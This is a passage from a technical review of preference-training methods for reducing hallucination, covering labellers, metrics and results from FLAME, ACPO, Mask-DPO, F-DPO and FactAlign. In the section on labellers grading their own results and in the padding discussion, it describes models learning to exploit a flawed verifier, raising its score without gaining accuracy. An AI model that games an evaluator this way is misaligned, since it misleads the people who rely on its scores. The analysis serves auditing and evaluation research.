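Retrieval makes a large difference to a reference-based labeller. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge InstructGPT's claims without any passages, it accepted 82.1% of them, whereas human checkers had found support for 42.5%. With passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT accepted 47.6%, and most of its errors were still unsupported claims that it accepted.

A variant built on Llama came closer to the human average for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, although it was worse than ChatGPT at judging single claims. Its errors in both directions cancelled out over many biographies. That is fine for ranking models, but a preference pair depends on only two scores. If one answer has 17 supported claims out of 20 and the other has 16, one misjudged claim can produce a tie and two can reverse the pair.

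The reference text has gaps too. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 claims that annotators had marked unsupported and found three labelling errors, typically because the annotator had read only the subject's own page. For example, Zamfir Arbore's work for the newspaper *Românul* appears on the newspaper's page but not on his own. A program that searches one article per person will make the same mistake and penalise obscure but true details. Tian and colleagues also had to limit their topics to people and conditions with Wikipedia pages.

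Searching the web removes that limit. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) used VeriScore to label ten answers to each prompt, which produced 3,700 preference pairs. Some researchers instead use a verifier to compute the reward during online reinforcement learning.

### Agreement between a model's own answers

Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, simplified confidence-based labelling. Their method, ACPO, does not need GPT-3.5 or any questions:

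1. The model writes 30 answers to a prompt.
2. A program splits them into sentences and treats each sentence as one claim.
3. A small language model converts each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, and a clustering program groups similar sentences.
4. A sentence earns +1 if its group has at least two members and −1 if it stands alone. An answer's score is the sum.
5. The highest-scoring answer becomes "chosen" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected".

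An answer with six shared sentences and two unique ones scores 4. Unlike the earlier score, this one depends on the answer's content. If only one of the 30 biographies calls Ma a flautist, that sentence will probably subtract a point. The score still has two weaknesses, since a sentence may mix true and false claims, and sentences that differ only in a date may end up in the same group.

The table below shows a comparison with FactAlign, an earlier method that uses FActScore labels and a different training objective. LongFact is a set of questions that call for long factual answers. Each cell gives the share of claims that FActScore rated as supported and the average number of claims per answer.

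| Model and test | Before training | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 79.8% of 121 | 83.3% of 120 | 82.1% of 144 |
| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 55.9% of 61 | 57.1% of 57 | 58.0% of 68 |
| Phi-3-mini, LongFact | 78.0% of 90 | 81.2% of 114 | 84.6% of 71 |
| Phi-3-mini, biographies | 41.7% of 88 | 47.1% of 101 | 51.8% of 67 |

ACPO leads in claim precision by an average of 1.95 points, which is impressive for a method that uses no outside information. On Phi-3, though, much of the lead comes from making fewer claims. Multiplying the two figures in a cell gives a rough count of supported claims. For Phi-3's biographies, that count is 35 with ACPO, 48 with FactAlign and 37 before training. On Llama-3, ACPO leads in both precision and this count.

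The method is also much faster than using GPT-4. Scoring the answers to one prompt took 3.3 seconds, compared with 922 seconds when GPT-4 checked each sentence and 1,376 seconds when GPT-4 also extracted the claims. Processing all 2,097 training prompts one at a time would take about 2 hours with this method, and about 22 or 33 days with the two GPT-4 methods. A person who spends nine minutes on each answer would need four and a half hours for the 30 answers to a single prompt.

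Agreement between a model's answers is a poor guide to correctness when the model keeps making the same mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error *self-consistent* if the model gives the same wrong answer in its most probable response and in 15 random samples. They tested a standard detector, which measures disagreement between samples, on four models and two sets of questions. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied from sample to sample, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

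If a misconception appears in 28 of 30 answers, ACPO rewards it 28 times, and training makes it even more probable. A larger model may not help, because Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors stay about as frequent or increase slightly as models grow, while variable errors become rarer. A different model is more promising, since Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

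Repeating the procedure can make answers less factual. After a second round of ACPO, Phi-3's answers agreed with each other more, but their FActScore fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Another possible cause is that preference training damages the calibration that the labels rely on. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that after DPO, Qwen3-4B's confidence predicted its correctness less accurately, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data kept it well calibrated. Confidence-based labels from any chat model therefore warrant caution, since most chat models have already had preference training.

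### Models that detect whether a source implies a sentence

When the user supplies a document, a fairly small model can check the answer against it. An *entailment* model takes a passage and a statement and estimates the probability that the passage implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) describes a typical procedure. For each summary sentence, a program finds the most relevant source sentences and estimates the probability that they imply it, then averages these probabilities over the summary. Maynez and colleagues used a simpler version in 2020 to choose among summaries from four systems, which improved faithfulness by almost five percentage points.

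Developers have since trained models specifically for this job. One of them, AlignScore, has only 355 million parameters and learned from 4.7 million examples, according to *FaithLens* (2025). General language models can also do the job, with mixed results. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that Qwen3-32B had a mean *balanced accuracy* of 77.6% across 11 human-annotated datasets, with a range from 60.2% to 90.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing would score 50%. Some of the apparent errors may be the annotators', because *FaithLens* cites a review that found 6.6% of the items in two such benchmarks mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous.

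*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) found systematic errors in these metrics. Such errors could bias the preference signal, while random errors of this size would only weaken it. When the researchers added the empty phrase "the document discusses" to summaries, scores from four specialised tools, including AlignScore, rose by an average of 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was about as much as scores rose when a person corrected a real error. In a hand-picked case, AlignScore's score for a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after the researchers added a sentence asserting that the summary matched the document.

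Averaging sentence scores can easily reward padding. If a summary's only sentence scores 0.3, adding a sentence copied from the source that scores 0.9 doubles the average to 0.6 without correcting the original sentence. When Ramprasad and Wallace appended random source sentences to inconsistent summaries, most of the tools scored the summaries higher. A model trained on labels from such a tool could learn to pad its summaries.

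GPT-4o-mini, which was only prompted to rate consistency, was much harder to fool, but it relied partly on facts learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents altered to contain falsehoods, along with one summary that matched the document and another that was true of the world. It scored the summary that didn't match the document higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the documents were unaltered. The effect is small, but it would matter more for documents about fiction, disputed claims or recent changes.

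A language model can also score several qualities separately. Unlike a preference label alone, these scores show why one answer was chosen over another. In one pair from *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024), both summaries included 60% of the key facts, but all the sentences in the chosen summary were factually correct, compared with 25% of those in the rejected one.

### How GPT-4 rewrote its own answers

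The methods so far choose between answers that a model has already written. For GPT-4, OpenAI had the model produce the better answer by correcting the worse one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the procedure, which covered closed-domain hallucinations, those that go beyond the material in the prompt:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 reads the prompt and the answer and lists every hallucination. If it finds none, the answer yields no pair.
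3. GPT-4 rewrites the answer without the hallucinations on the list.
4. GPT-4 checks the new answer in the same way. If it finds nothing, the original and the rewrite become a comparison pair. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

OpenAI added these pairs to the data for its reward model. In the Linden Harbour Museum example, the list for answer A should include the invented insurer. The rewrite might then say that repairs cost £2.4 million and that the city paid half. The error is almost the only difference between the two answers, so the pair trains the reward model on that error specifically.

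The method depends on step 2. If GPT-4 finds the invented insurer plausible and leaves it off the list, either the answer yields no pair or the insurer stays in the "chosen" rewrite. If GPT-4 wrongly lists a supported detail, the rewrite drops it and training favours the omission. Because the same model writes, checks and corrects the answers, it can miss the same kind of error in all five rounds.

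OpenAI relied on human judgments to reduce open-domain hallucinations, which are errors about the world in general. It collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, along with additional labelled comparisons. According to the report, OpenAI's measures against hallucination raised accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA to around 60%, from 30% for an earlier version. The report gives no separate result for the rewritten pairs, and TruthfulQA mostly tests knowledge of the world, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the rewriting worked.

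### Combining imperfect metrics

If every metric misses some errors, one remedy is to trust a label only when different metrics agree on it. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, tried this with two metrics that take little compute: SBERTScore, which measures how similar each summary sentence is to the closest source sentence, and SummaC-Conv, which uses an entailment model.

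The two metrics use different scales, so Ye and colleagues used only which of two similar summaries each metric scored higher. They kept a pair for training only if both metrics ranked the same summary higher. This discarded between 27% and 37% of pairs, depending on the model and the dataset.

A little arithmetic shows why agreement helps. Suppose each metric orders a pair correctly with probability $a$ and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right with probability

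$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1-a)^2}.$$

With $a = 0.8$, the metrics disagree on 32% of pairs and are right on about 94% of the rest. Real metrics share some errors, which makes the gain smaller. If they made exactly the same errors, they would never disagree and the filter would do nothing.

The table shows results for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, graded by AlignScore (here on a scale up to 100). The preference pairs came from each model's two most probable summaries.

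| | Before DPO | SBERTScore only | SummaC only | Both, no filter | Both, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 82.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

Training on labels from a single metric sometimes made the model worse. The filtered combination of metrics beat the better single metric in 15 of 16 comparisons, which covered two datasets and two ways of making pairs. The filter itself is less clearly useful, since it improved on the unfiltered combination in only 11 of the 16. The gains were much larger for BART, a small, older model, than for the two newest models.

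Ye and colleagues had no people rate the summaries, so it is only partly known how their labels compare with human judgement. For three models, they compared their method with RLHF based on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. RLHF lowered AlignScore for all three, for example from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART, while their method raised BART's score to 94.2. However, the human preferences were about overall quality, so the difference may be due as much to what was being judged as to whether people or machines judged it.

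However, when GPT-4o-mini judged overall quality, it preferred the summaries from the combined metrics to those from RLHF only 39% to 43% of the time, mostly because the RLHF summaries had more detail. Training on labels from the combined metrics will probably produce more cautious summaries, which some readers will like less.

### When the labeller also grades the result

A labeller's mistakes affect which answers become "chosen", so training can teach a model to produce whatever the labeller overrates. If the same tool then grades the model, it counts more of those overrated answers as improvement.

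Take an invented verifier that accepts every claim about awards. Before and after training, a model writes biographies with ten claims each:

| | True claims | False claims, caught | False claims, missed | Verifier's score | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 3 | 1 | 70% | 60% |
| After | 6 | 1 | 3 | 90% | 60% |

The model has learned to replace detectable errors with false awards. The verifier reports a gain of 20 points, although accuracy has not changed.

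Tian and colleagues were aware of this risk, since FActScore both labelled their best training data and graded the result. They hired people to count the correct and incorrect facts in answers from Llama-1 before and after training on reference-based labels:

| | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 |
| Biographies, people | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 |
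| Medical questions, FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 |
| Medical questions, people | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 |

Human evaluators confirmed all of the gain that FActScore measured on biographies and about two thirds of the gain on medical questions. The improvement was therefore real, but FActScore probably overstated it for medicine. The evaluators used the same Wikipedia articles as FActScore, so they could catch its mistakes in checking claims against the articles but not problems with the articles themselves.

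A second automatic evaluator, such as FActScore in the Mask-DPO experiments, costs little to run, but it is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Ye and colleagues used SummaC as one of their two labellers and graded with AlignScore. Both metrics are based on entailment, so some of the measured gain may come from weaknesses they share. They also had ChatGPT classify errors, and it found more error-free summaries after training. This is somewhat better evidence because ChatGPT works differently.

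Two evaluators with similar overall results can still disagree about individual items. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that detect false citations, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B had similar detection rates but agreed only moderately on individual entries (Cohen's kappa of 0.454). Items on which two such models disagree are good candidates for an auditor to check.

The audit also needs a random sample of claims that the labeller accepted, because these include the errors it missed. In the invented example, one in seven accepted claims was false before training and one in three was false afterwards. A rise like this shows that the model has learned to exploit the labeller, even while the score it gets from the labeller improves. At four dollars per biography, checking 100 biographies from before training and 100 from after would cost about $800.

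## Choosing the two answers and the training objective

Preference training depends on which two answers are compared, as well as on how well they are labelled. A bad choice of answers can cancel the benefit of good labels. In one experiment described below, the preferred answers were far more accurate than the rejected ones, yet training on these pairs made the model hallucinate much more.

This can happen because DPO trains on every difference between the two answers, and a difference in accuracy is often hard to learn. If the chosen answers are also shorter, more detailed or in a different style, the model can learn that difference instead.

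### Where the two answers come from

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Irrelevant difference the model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer, with a higher score | The model's own answer, with a lower score | Length |
| A person's correction of the model's answer | The original answer | The corrector's wording, and a habit of leaving things out |
| An answer written with documents in view | The model's answer from memory | More specific detail, whether or not the model knows it |
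| Another model's answer | The model's own answer | The other model's style and format |
| A true answer | The same answer with errors inserted | The style of the program that inserted the errors |

Two samples from one model share a style and draw on the same knowledge, so they have the fewest irrelevant differences. The main one that remains is length. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the more factual sample tends to be shorter because it contains fewer false statements, and DPO on such pairs produces much shorter answers. One remedy is to pair answers of similar length. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) also points out that two samples cannot teach a model to drop an error that both contain.

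A minimal correction can remove such an error, but the model may be very unlikely to write the corrected answer itself. The same is true of answers from people or other models.

DPO has trouble with improbable answers because it scales the reference model's probabilities up or down. If the reference model writes an answer once in a billion attempts, making that answer a hundred times as probable still leaves it at one in ten million. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) makes this argument for models that describe images. It found that a model's usual hallucinations remained dominant after training on answers from elsewhere, but that training on the model's own answers suppressed them directly. As a compromise, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* proposes fine-tuning the model on the corrected answers first, so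 that they become probable, and then starting DPO from the fine-tuned model.

### FLAME's pilot study

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested whether more accurate training answers make a more accurate model. They had Llama-2-7B write ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory, and ten more with retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, then continued with DPO in two ways:

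- *Ranking the model's own answers.* FActScore compared every two of the ten biographies written from memory, and the higher-scoring one became "chosen".
- *Preferring retrieval.* A biography written with passages was "chosen" and one written from memory was "rejected".

They tested the models on 183 other people, without giving them any passages except in the second row of the table.

| Model | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
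|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Before training, with passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies with passages | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, ranking its own answers | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, preferring retrieval | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

DPO on the model's own answers, ranked by FActScore, raised its FActScore from 37.9 to 41.6. DPO that favored biographies written with retrieved passages lowered the score from 35.7 to 23.5, even though those biographies were much more accurate. The two runs started from different fine-tuned models, but the 2.2-point gap between them at the start cannot account for the 18.1-point gap at the end. The improvement is less certain than the decline because FActScore was used both to choose the pairs and to grade the result. The improvement is also small,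 since the final score is only 2.5 points above the untrained model's.

### FLAME's full method

Biographies are a special case because accuracy is nearly all that matters. For a general assistant, Lin and colleagues needed to reduce false claims without making the model less helpful. They used Llama-2-70B and proceeded as follows:

1. A model sorts 3,200 training instructions by whether they need factual knowledge. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" does, but a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not. About a third of the instructions do.
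2. For those instructions, answers from the pretrained model replace the human-written ones. The pretrained model writes ten answers to each, after seeing five similar instructions with human answers. Fine-tuning then uses these answers along with the human answers to the other instructions.
3. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each instruction in a larger set and rates their helpfulness from 1 to 5. The highest- and lowest-rated answers form a helpfulness pair.
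4. For instructions that need facts, a verifier also calculates each answer's claim precision using Wikipedia. The answers with the highest and lowest precision form a factuality pair, unless their helpfulness ratings differ by more than 0.5.
5. DPO trains the model on 18,603 helpfulness pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs.

The limit of 0.5 in step 4 keeps helpfulness from becoming one of the irrelevant differences. The table gives results on biographies. For the win rates, a GPT-4 model judged comparisons with the standard model on 805 general instructions.

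| Training | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with five examples in the prompt | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 | – |
| Human answers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Human answers, then helpfulness pairs (standard) | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Human answers, then factuality pairs | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME's fine-tuning only | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 29.1% |
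| FLAME in full | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Compared with standard training, FLAME raised the FActScore by 5.6 points and produced 6.5 fewer wrong claims per biography, slightly more correct claims, and no loss in the win rate. But standard training had lowered the score by 10.8 points, so FLAME recovered about half of the loss. Most of the remaining gap comes from longer answers. The pretrained model made about 29 claims per biography, while FLAME made about 54, many of them wrong.

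Training on factuality pairs alone reduced errors but made the model less helpful than standard training did. Creating the pairs from all instructions, including requests for stories, similarly reduced helpfulness. In a comparison without FLAME's fine-tuning step, doing so lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8% and raised FActScore by 1.8 points.

Training on more pairs did not help either. Lin and colleagues tried using every pair of answers whose precision differed by at least 0.2, instead of only the best and worst answers. This raised the number of factuality pairs from 3,315 to 5,126, but the FActScore barely changed, from 44.9 to 45.0.

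In one example, the standard model wrote a detailed biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known person, with many errors, while FLAME wrote a shorter one. For Ji Sung, who is better known, both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies. This is desirable because FLAME cuts detail mainly where it lacks knowledge.

### Mask-DPO's sampling test

Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied who wrote the answers for Mask-DPO, their method of leaving misleading sentences out of the DPO loss. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of answer pairs. Llama wrote both answers in the first set, and InternLM2-7B wrote both in the second. Llama also wrote both in the third, but was given a reference document for the chosen answers.

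| Who wrote the pairs | Correct sentences | FActScore | Sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.19% | 19.43% | 5.3 |
| Llama | 77.53% | 25.56% | 4.0 |
| InternLM | 59.43% | 21.33% | 4.0 |
| Llama, with a document for chosen answers only | 39.43% | 16.16% | 12.6 |

Answers from the other model helped, but much less than Llama's own. When Llama was given a document to write the chosen answers, training left it worse than before, even though those answers should have been the most accurate. Gu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the two answers came from different prompts.

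The last column suggests a more specific explanation. After training with documents, the model wrote about three times as many sentences as after training on its own answers. It averaged 5.0 correct and 7.6 wrong sentences per answer, up from 2.6 and 2.7 before training. The chosen answers were probably longer than the rejected ones, because a model given a document has more to write about. If so, the trained model learned to write at length but no longer had a document to draw on.

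### Do unfamiliar facts teach a model to make things up?

Lin and colleagues have a different explanation, the leading one in the field. They argue that training a model on facts it has not already learned teaches it to assert things without knowledge. Suppose a chosen biography gives a minor botanist's birthplace as Ghent, a fact the model has never encountered. The model is unlikely to retain the fact, but it can easily learn that biographies state a birthplace, so it will name a city when asked about another obscure botanist.

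Experiments with supervised fine-tuning support part of this account. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of unfamiliar facts in question-and-answer training data. The model learned these facts more slowly than familiar ones, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on known facts left out of the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained no new facts.

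However, these experiments may show forgetting rather than a habit of making things up. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* interprets its results as forgetting. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damaged what a model knew about earlier ones, and that mixing old facts into the new training data only partly prevented this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few known facts late in training reduced hallucination.

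Of the two explanations, forgetting should reduce the number of true claims in long answers, while a habit of unsupported assertion should add false ones. In FLAME's pilot, preferring answers written with retrieval lowered the number of true claims only from 13.5 to 12.7 but raised the number of false ones from 23.7 to 34.9. In the Mask-DPO test with documents, the number of true sentences rose. Forgetting therefore explains little of the damage in either study.

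Length is harder to rule out because it could account for much of the Mask-DPO result, but it fits FLAME's pilot less well. Biographies written with passages averaged 34.5 claims, slightly fewer than the 36.4 in those written from memory, yet the model trained to prefer the ones written with passages averaged 47.6. It seems to have learned something about the kind of detail in the chosen biographies and then produced too much of it.

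The InternLM result is a problem for the simplest version of the leading account. InternLM's answers presumably contained some facts that Llama did not know, yet training on them raised the share of correct sentences by ten points. Whether unfamiliar facts do harm apparently depends on where they occur. In the InternLM pairs, they could appear in both answers, so preferring one answer did not consistently reward them. When only the chosen answer drew on a document, the unfamiliar facts were concentrated in the answer that training reinforced.

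A narrower claim fits all the results, which is that DPO teaches a model to make unsupported claims when the chosen answers contain more unfamiliar facts than the rejected ones. This would also explain why fine-tuning on biographies with passages did much less damage than DPO in FLAME's pilot, since fine-tuning has no rejected answers to contrast with the chosen ones. Neither study tested this directly by matching the answers for length and limiting the chosen ones to facts that the model can recall without the document.

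### How many errors to insert

Unfamiliar facts are less of a concern when the model has the source in its prompt, as in summarization. A developer can then use a good summary as the chosen answer and insert errors into a copy to make the rejected one. This guarantees, without a labeller, that the rejected answer is worse, but the inserted errors may differ from those the model makes naturally.

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, used this method to train small models from the Qwen2.5 family. They inserted two kinds of error into reference summaries:

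- *Wrong details.* A program finds names, dates and similar items, and a language model replaces them with close but false values. "March 2019" might become "May 2018".
- *Unsupported additions.* A language model paraphrases sentences and works in information that the source does not contain. At the low level it rewrites one sentence, and at the high level between half and all of them.

The table shows results for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters. GPT-4o split each summary into statements and checked them against the source.

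| Errors in the rejected summaries | Share of supported statements |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Wrong details | 0.71 |
| Wrong details and low additions | 0.77 |
| Wrong details and high additions | 0.71 |
| Wrong details with low and high additions | 0.74 |

Combining wrong details with one rewritten sentence gave the best result, but the benefit disappeared when the program rewrote more of the summary. Lakara and colleagues warn that uncontrolled insertion can make the model learn the style of the chosen answers instead of their faithfulness. Their paraphrasing prompt lets the language model "enhance the sentence with relevant details", so a fully rewritten summary could differ from the original in every sentence, and the model being trained could tell the two apart without reading the source.

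Lakara and colleagues also tried pairing each chosen summary with three rejected ones, which had one sentence, half the sentences and all the sentences rewritten. Their methods included combining the three log-ratios in the DPO loss and treating the summaries as three separate pairs. For the smallest model, a single rejected summary gave 0.77, while every method with three gave 0.73 or 0.74. They conclude that additional rejected answers add noise and ambiguity, which distract the model from the difference between faithful and unfaithful text.

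Another explanation is that the sets of three included heavily rewritten summaries, which had already done badly on their own. The experiment changed both the number of rejected summaries and the amount of rewriting, so their effects cannot be separated. Three rejected summaries with one rewritten sentence each might have worked as well as one.

The differences are also small. The standard deviation for the smallest model's DPO result was 0.04, as large as its gain over the 0.73 in the first row. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 when trained with one rejected summary and 0.92 or 0.93 with three. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.96 with both DPO and supervised fine-tuning. Lightly edited rejected answers are a reasonable default, but the evidence against using several is weak.

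### Swapping pairs and adding a margin

When a project already has ordinary preference pairs, it can repair them instead of creating new ones. F-DPO, the method in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, does this with one yes-or-no label per answer. Let $e = 1$ if an answer contains a hallucination and $e = 0$ if it does not. For each pair, F-DPO calculates

$$\Delta = e_l - e_w,$$

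where $w$ stands for the chosen answer and $l$ for the rejected one. If $\Delta = -1$, the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is not, so F-DPO swaps them and $\Delta$ becomes 1. If both answers have the same label, $\Delta$ is 0 and the original preference stands. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{F\text{-}DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \lambda\Delta]\big)\Big],$$

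where $h$ is an answer's log-ratio, as in the DPO loss, and $\lambda$ is the margin. The researchers recommend $\lambda = 100$. When $\Delta = 0$, this is ordinary DPO.

In an example from the paper, someone asks for the capital of Australia. An annotator prefers a confident answer that names Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the plain answer "Canberra". The labels are $e_w = 1$ and $e_l = 0$, so $\Delta = -1$ and F-DPO swaps the answers, which makes "Canberra" the chosen answer and $\Delta = 1$.

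Suppose that at some point in training the log-ratio is +2 for "Canberra" and −3 for the Sydney answer, and that $\beta = 0.1$. The gap is 5:

| | Value inside $\sigma$ | Loss | Weight of the pair in the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO after the swap | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| F-DPO | 0.1 × (5 − 100) = −9.5 | 9.50 | 0.9999 |

The margin mainly affects the pair's weight, which falls to 0.05 at a gap of about 129, compared with about 29 in ordinary DPO. Training therefore keeps pushing the two answers apart at gaps where ordinary DPO would have little effect. This also lets the model move further from the reference model, which may be why the researchers warn that margins above 100 bring little benefit and can suppress other qualities, such as helpfulness.

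The 45,000 pairs were built from a general preference dataset, and GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer as factual or hallucinated. To provide enough pairs with different labels, a language model also rewrote correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. In the final mix, 20,000 pairs had a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one, 15,000 had two factual answers and 10,000 had two hallucinated ones.

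F-DPO improved Qwen3-8B the most, lowering its hallucination rate from 0.424 to 0.084. Ordinary DPO lowered it only to 0.302. Adding the swap alone gave 0.280 and adding the margin alone gave 0.150, so most of the gain over ordinary DPO came from the margin. F-DPO reduced the rate in six of seven models, while ordinary DPO increased it in five.

The hallucination rate was the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 for factuality, on a scale from 0 to 10 and without a reference text. GPT-4o-mini had also labelled the training data, and the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample of answers ($r = 0.8$), but the training could still have taught the model to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

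The judge also seems to have scored responses on more than factuality. In one published example, the prompt asks for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. The model trained with ordinary DPO complies and scores 1, partly because the response "promotes illegal and unethical actions". The F-DPO model refuses and scores 9. Part of the drop in the hallucination rate may therefore come from refusing harmful requests.

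On AlpacaEval, a separate set of general instructions, the same judge found that Qwen3-8B had a hallucination rate of 0.017 before training and 0.030 after F-DPO, so there was no improvement on prompts where the model was already doing well. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO for most of the other models on this test, but the differences were small. The fivefold reduction on Qwen3-8B should therefore not be taken as typical.

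TruthfulQA provides a check that does not depend on GPT-4o-mini. On 500 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-14B picked the single correct answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. On a version with several correct answers, its score rose from 0.357 to 0.531 with F-DPO. This is good evidence that the model became better at recognizing misconceptions. It is weaker evidence about the answers the model writes itself, which became slightly less similar to the reference answers.

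### FactAlign and training without pairs

A project can also avoid pairs altogether. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, label each answer and each sentence as good or bad, using a method called Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). KTO compares an answer's log-ratio with a baseline $z_0$, which measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. The loss for one answer is

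$$\ell(y) = \begin{cases} c_+\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good,}\\[4pt] c_-\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-h(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad,}\end{cases}$$

where $c_+$ and $c_-$ set the weight of good and bad answers. Training raises the probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones, without needing two answers to the same prompt.

FactAlign applies the same loss to each of an answer's $N$ sentences, treating the prompt and all earlier sentences as the context. The full objective is

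$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FactAlign}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y)\big] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(s_i)\Big],$$

with $\mu = 2$. The value of $\beta$ is 0.1 for answers and 0.5 for sentences, because a sentence's log-ratio is usually smaller. A sentence is good only if Wikipedia supports all its claims. An answer is good if its $F_1@100$, a score like VeriScore's, exceeds 0.75. Unlike Mask-DPO, FactAlign therefore pushes down a false sentence even in a good answer.

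Using $F_1@100$ strongly affects the result, because an answer needs about a hundred supported claims for full marks. The table shows averages on LongFact.

| Model | Claim precision, before and after | Claims per answer, before and after | $F_1@100$, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 77.4% → 79.6% | 66.8 → 135.1 | 61.7 → 86.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 74.4% → 78.3% | 81.5 → 106.7 | 66.9 → 82.3 |
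| Llama-3-8B | 71.9% → 78.5% | 121.5 → 132.6 | 80.0 → 87.3 |

Gemma's large gain in $F_1$ comes almost entirely from writing longer answers. Multiplying the averages suggests that its false claims rose from about 15 to 28 per answer, although the share of claims that were false fell slightly. Llama already wrote long answers, and its false claims fell from about 34 to 29 per answer. For a reader who wants fewer errors, FactAlign clearly helped Llama but arguably made Gemma worse.

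Huang and Chen also tested the parts of the method on Gemma. After one round of training, its $F_1@100$ was 77.1 with the sentence loss and 73.1 without it. Leaving out general preference data lowered the score to 61.3, and the model often repeated itself. After each round, the newly trained model answered new prompts, and the verifier labelled those answers for the next round. The score rose from 77.1 after one round to 86.5 after three. Repeated training on the same answers lowered the score because those answers no longer represented what the model would write. Online reinforcement learning reduces this problem by generating and scoring new answers throughout training.

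## When answers must follow a supplied document

FLAME, Mask-DPO and FactAlign check answers against reference texts as a convenient proxy for the truth. But when a user supplies a document and asks about its contents, the answer should follow the document, even where the document is wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that extracts symptoms from clinical notes. The program should record what the patient reported, even if that conflicts with medical knowledge.

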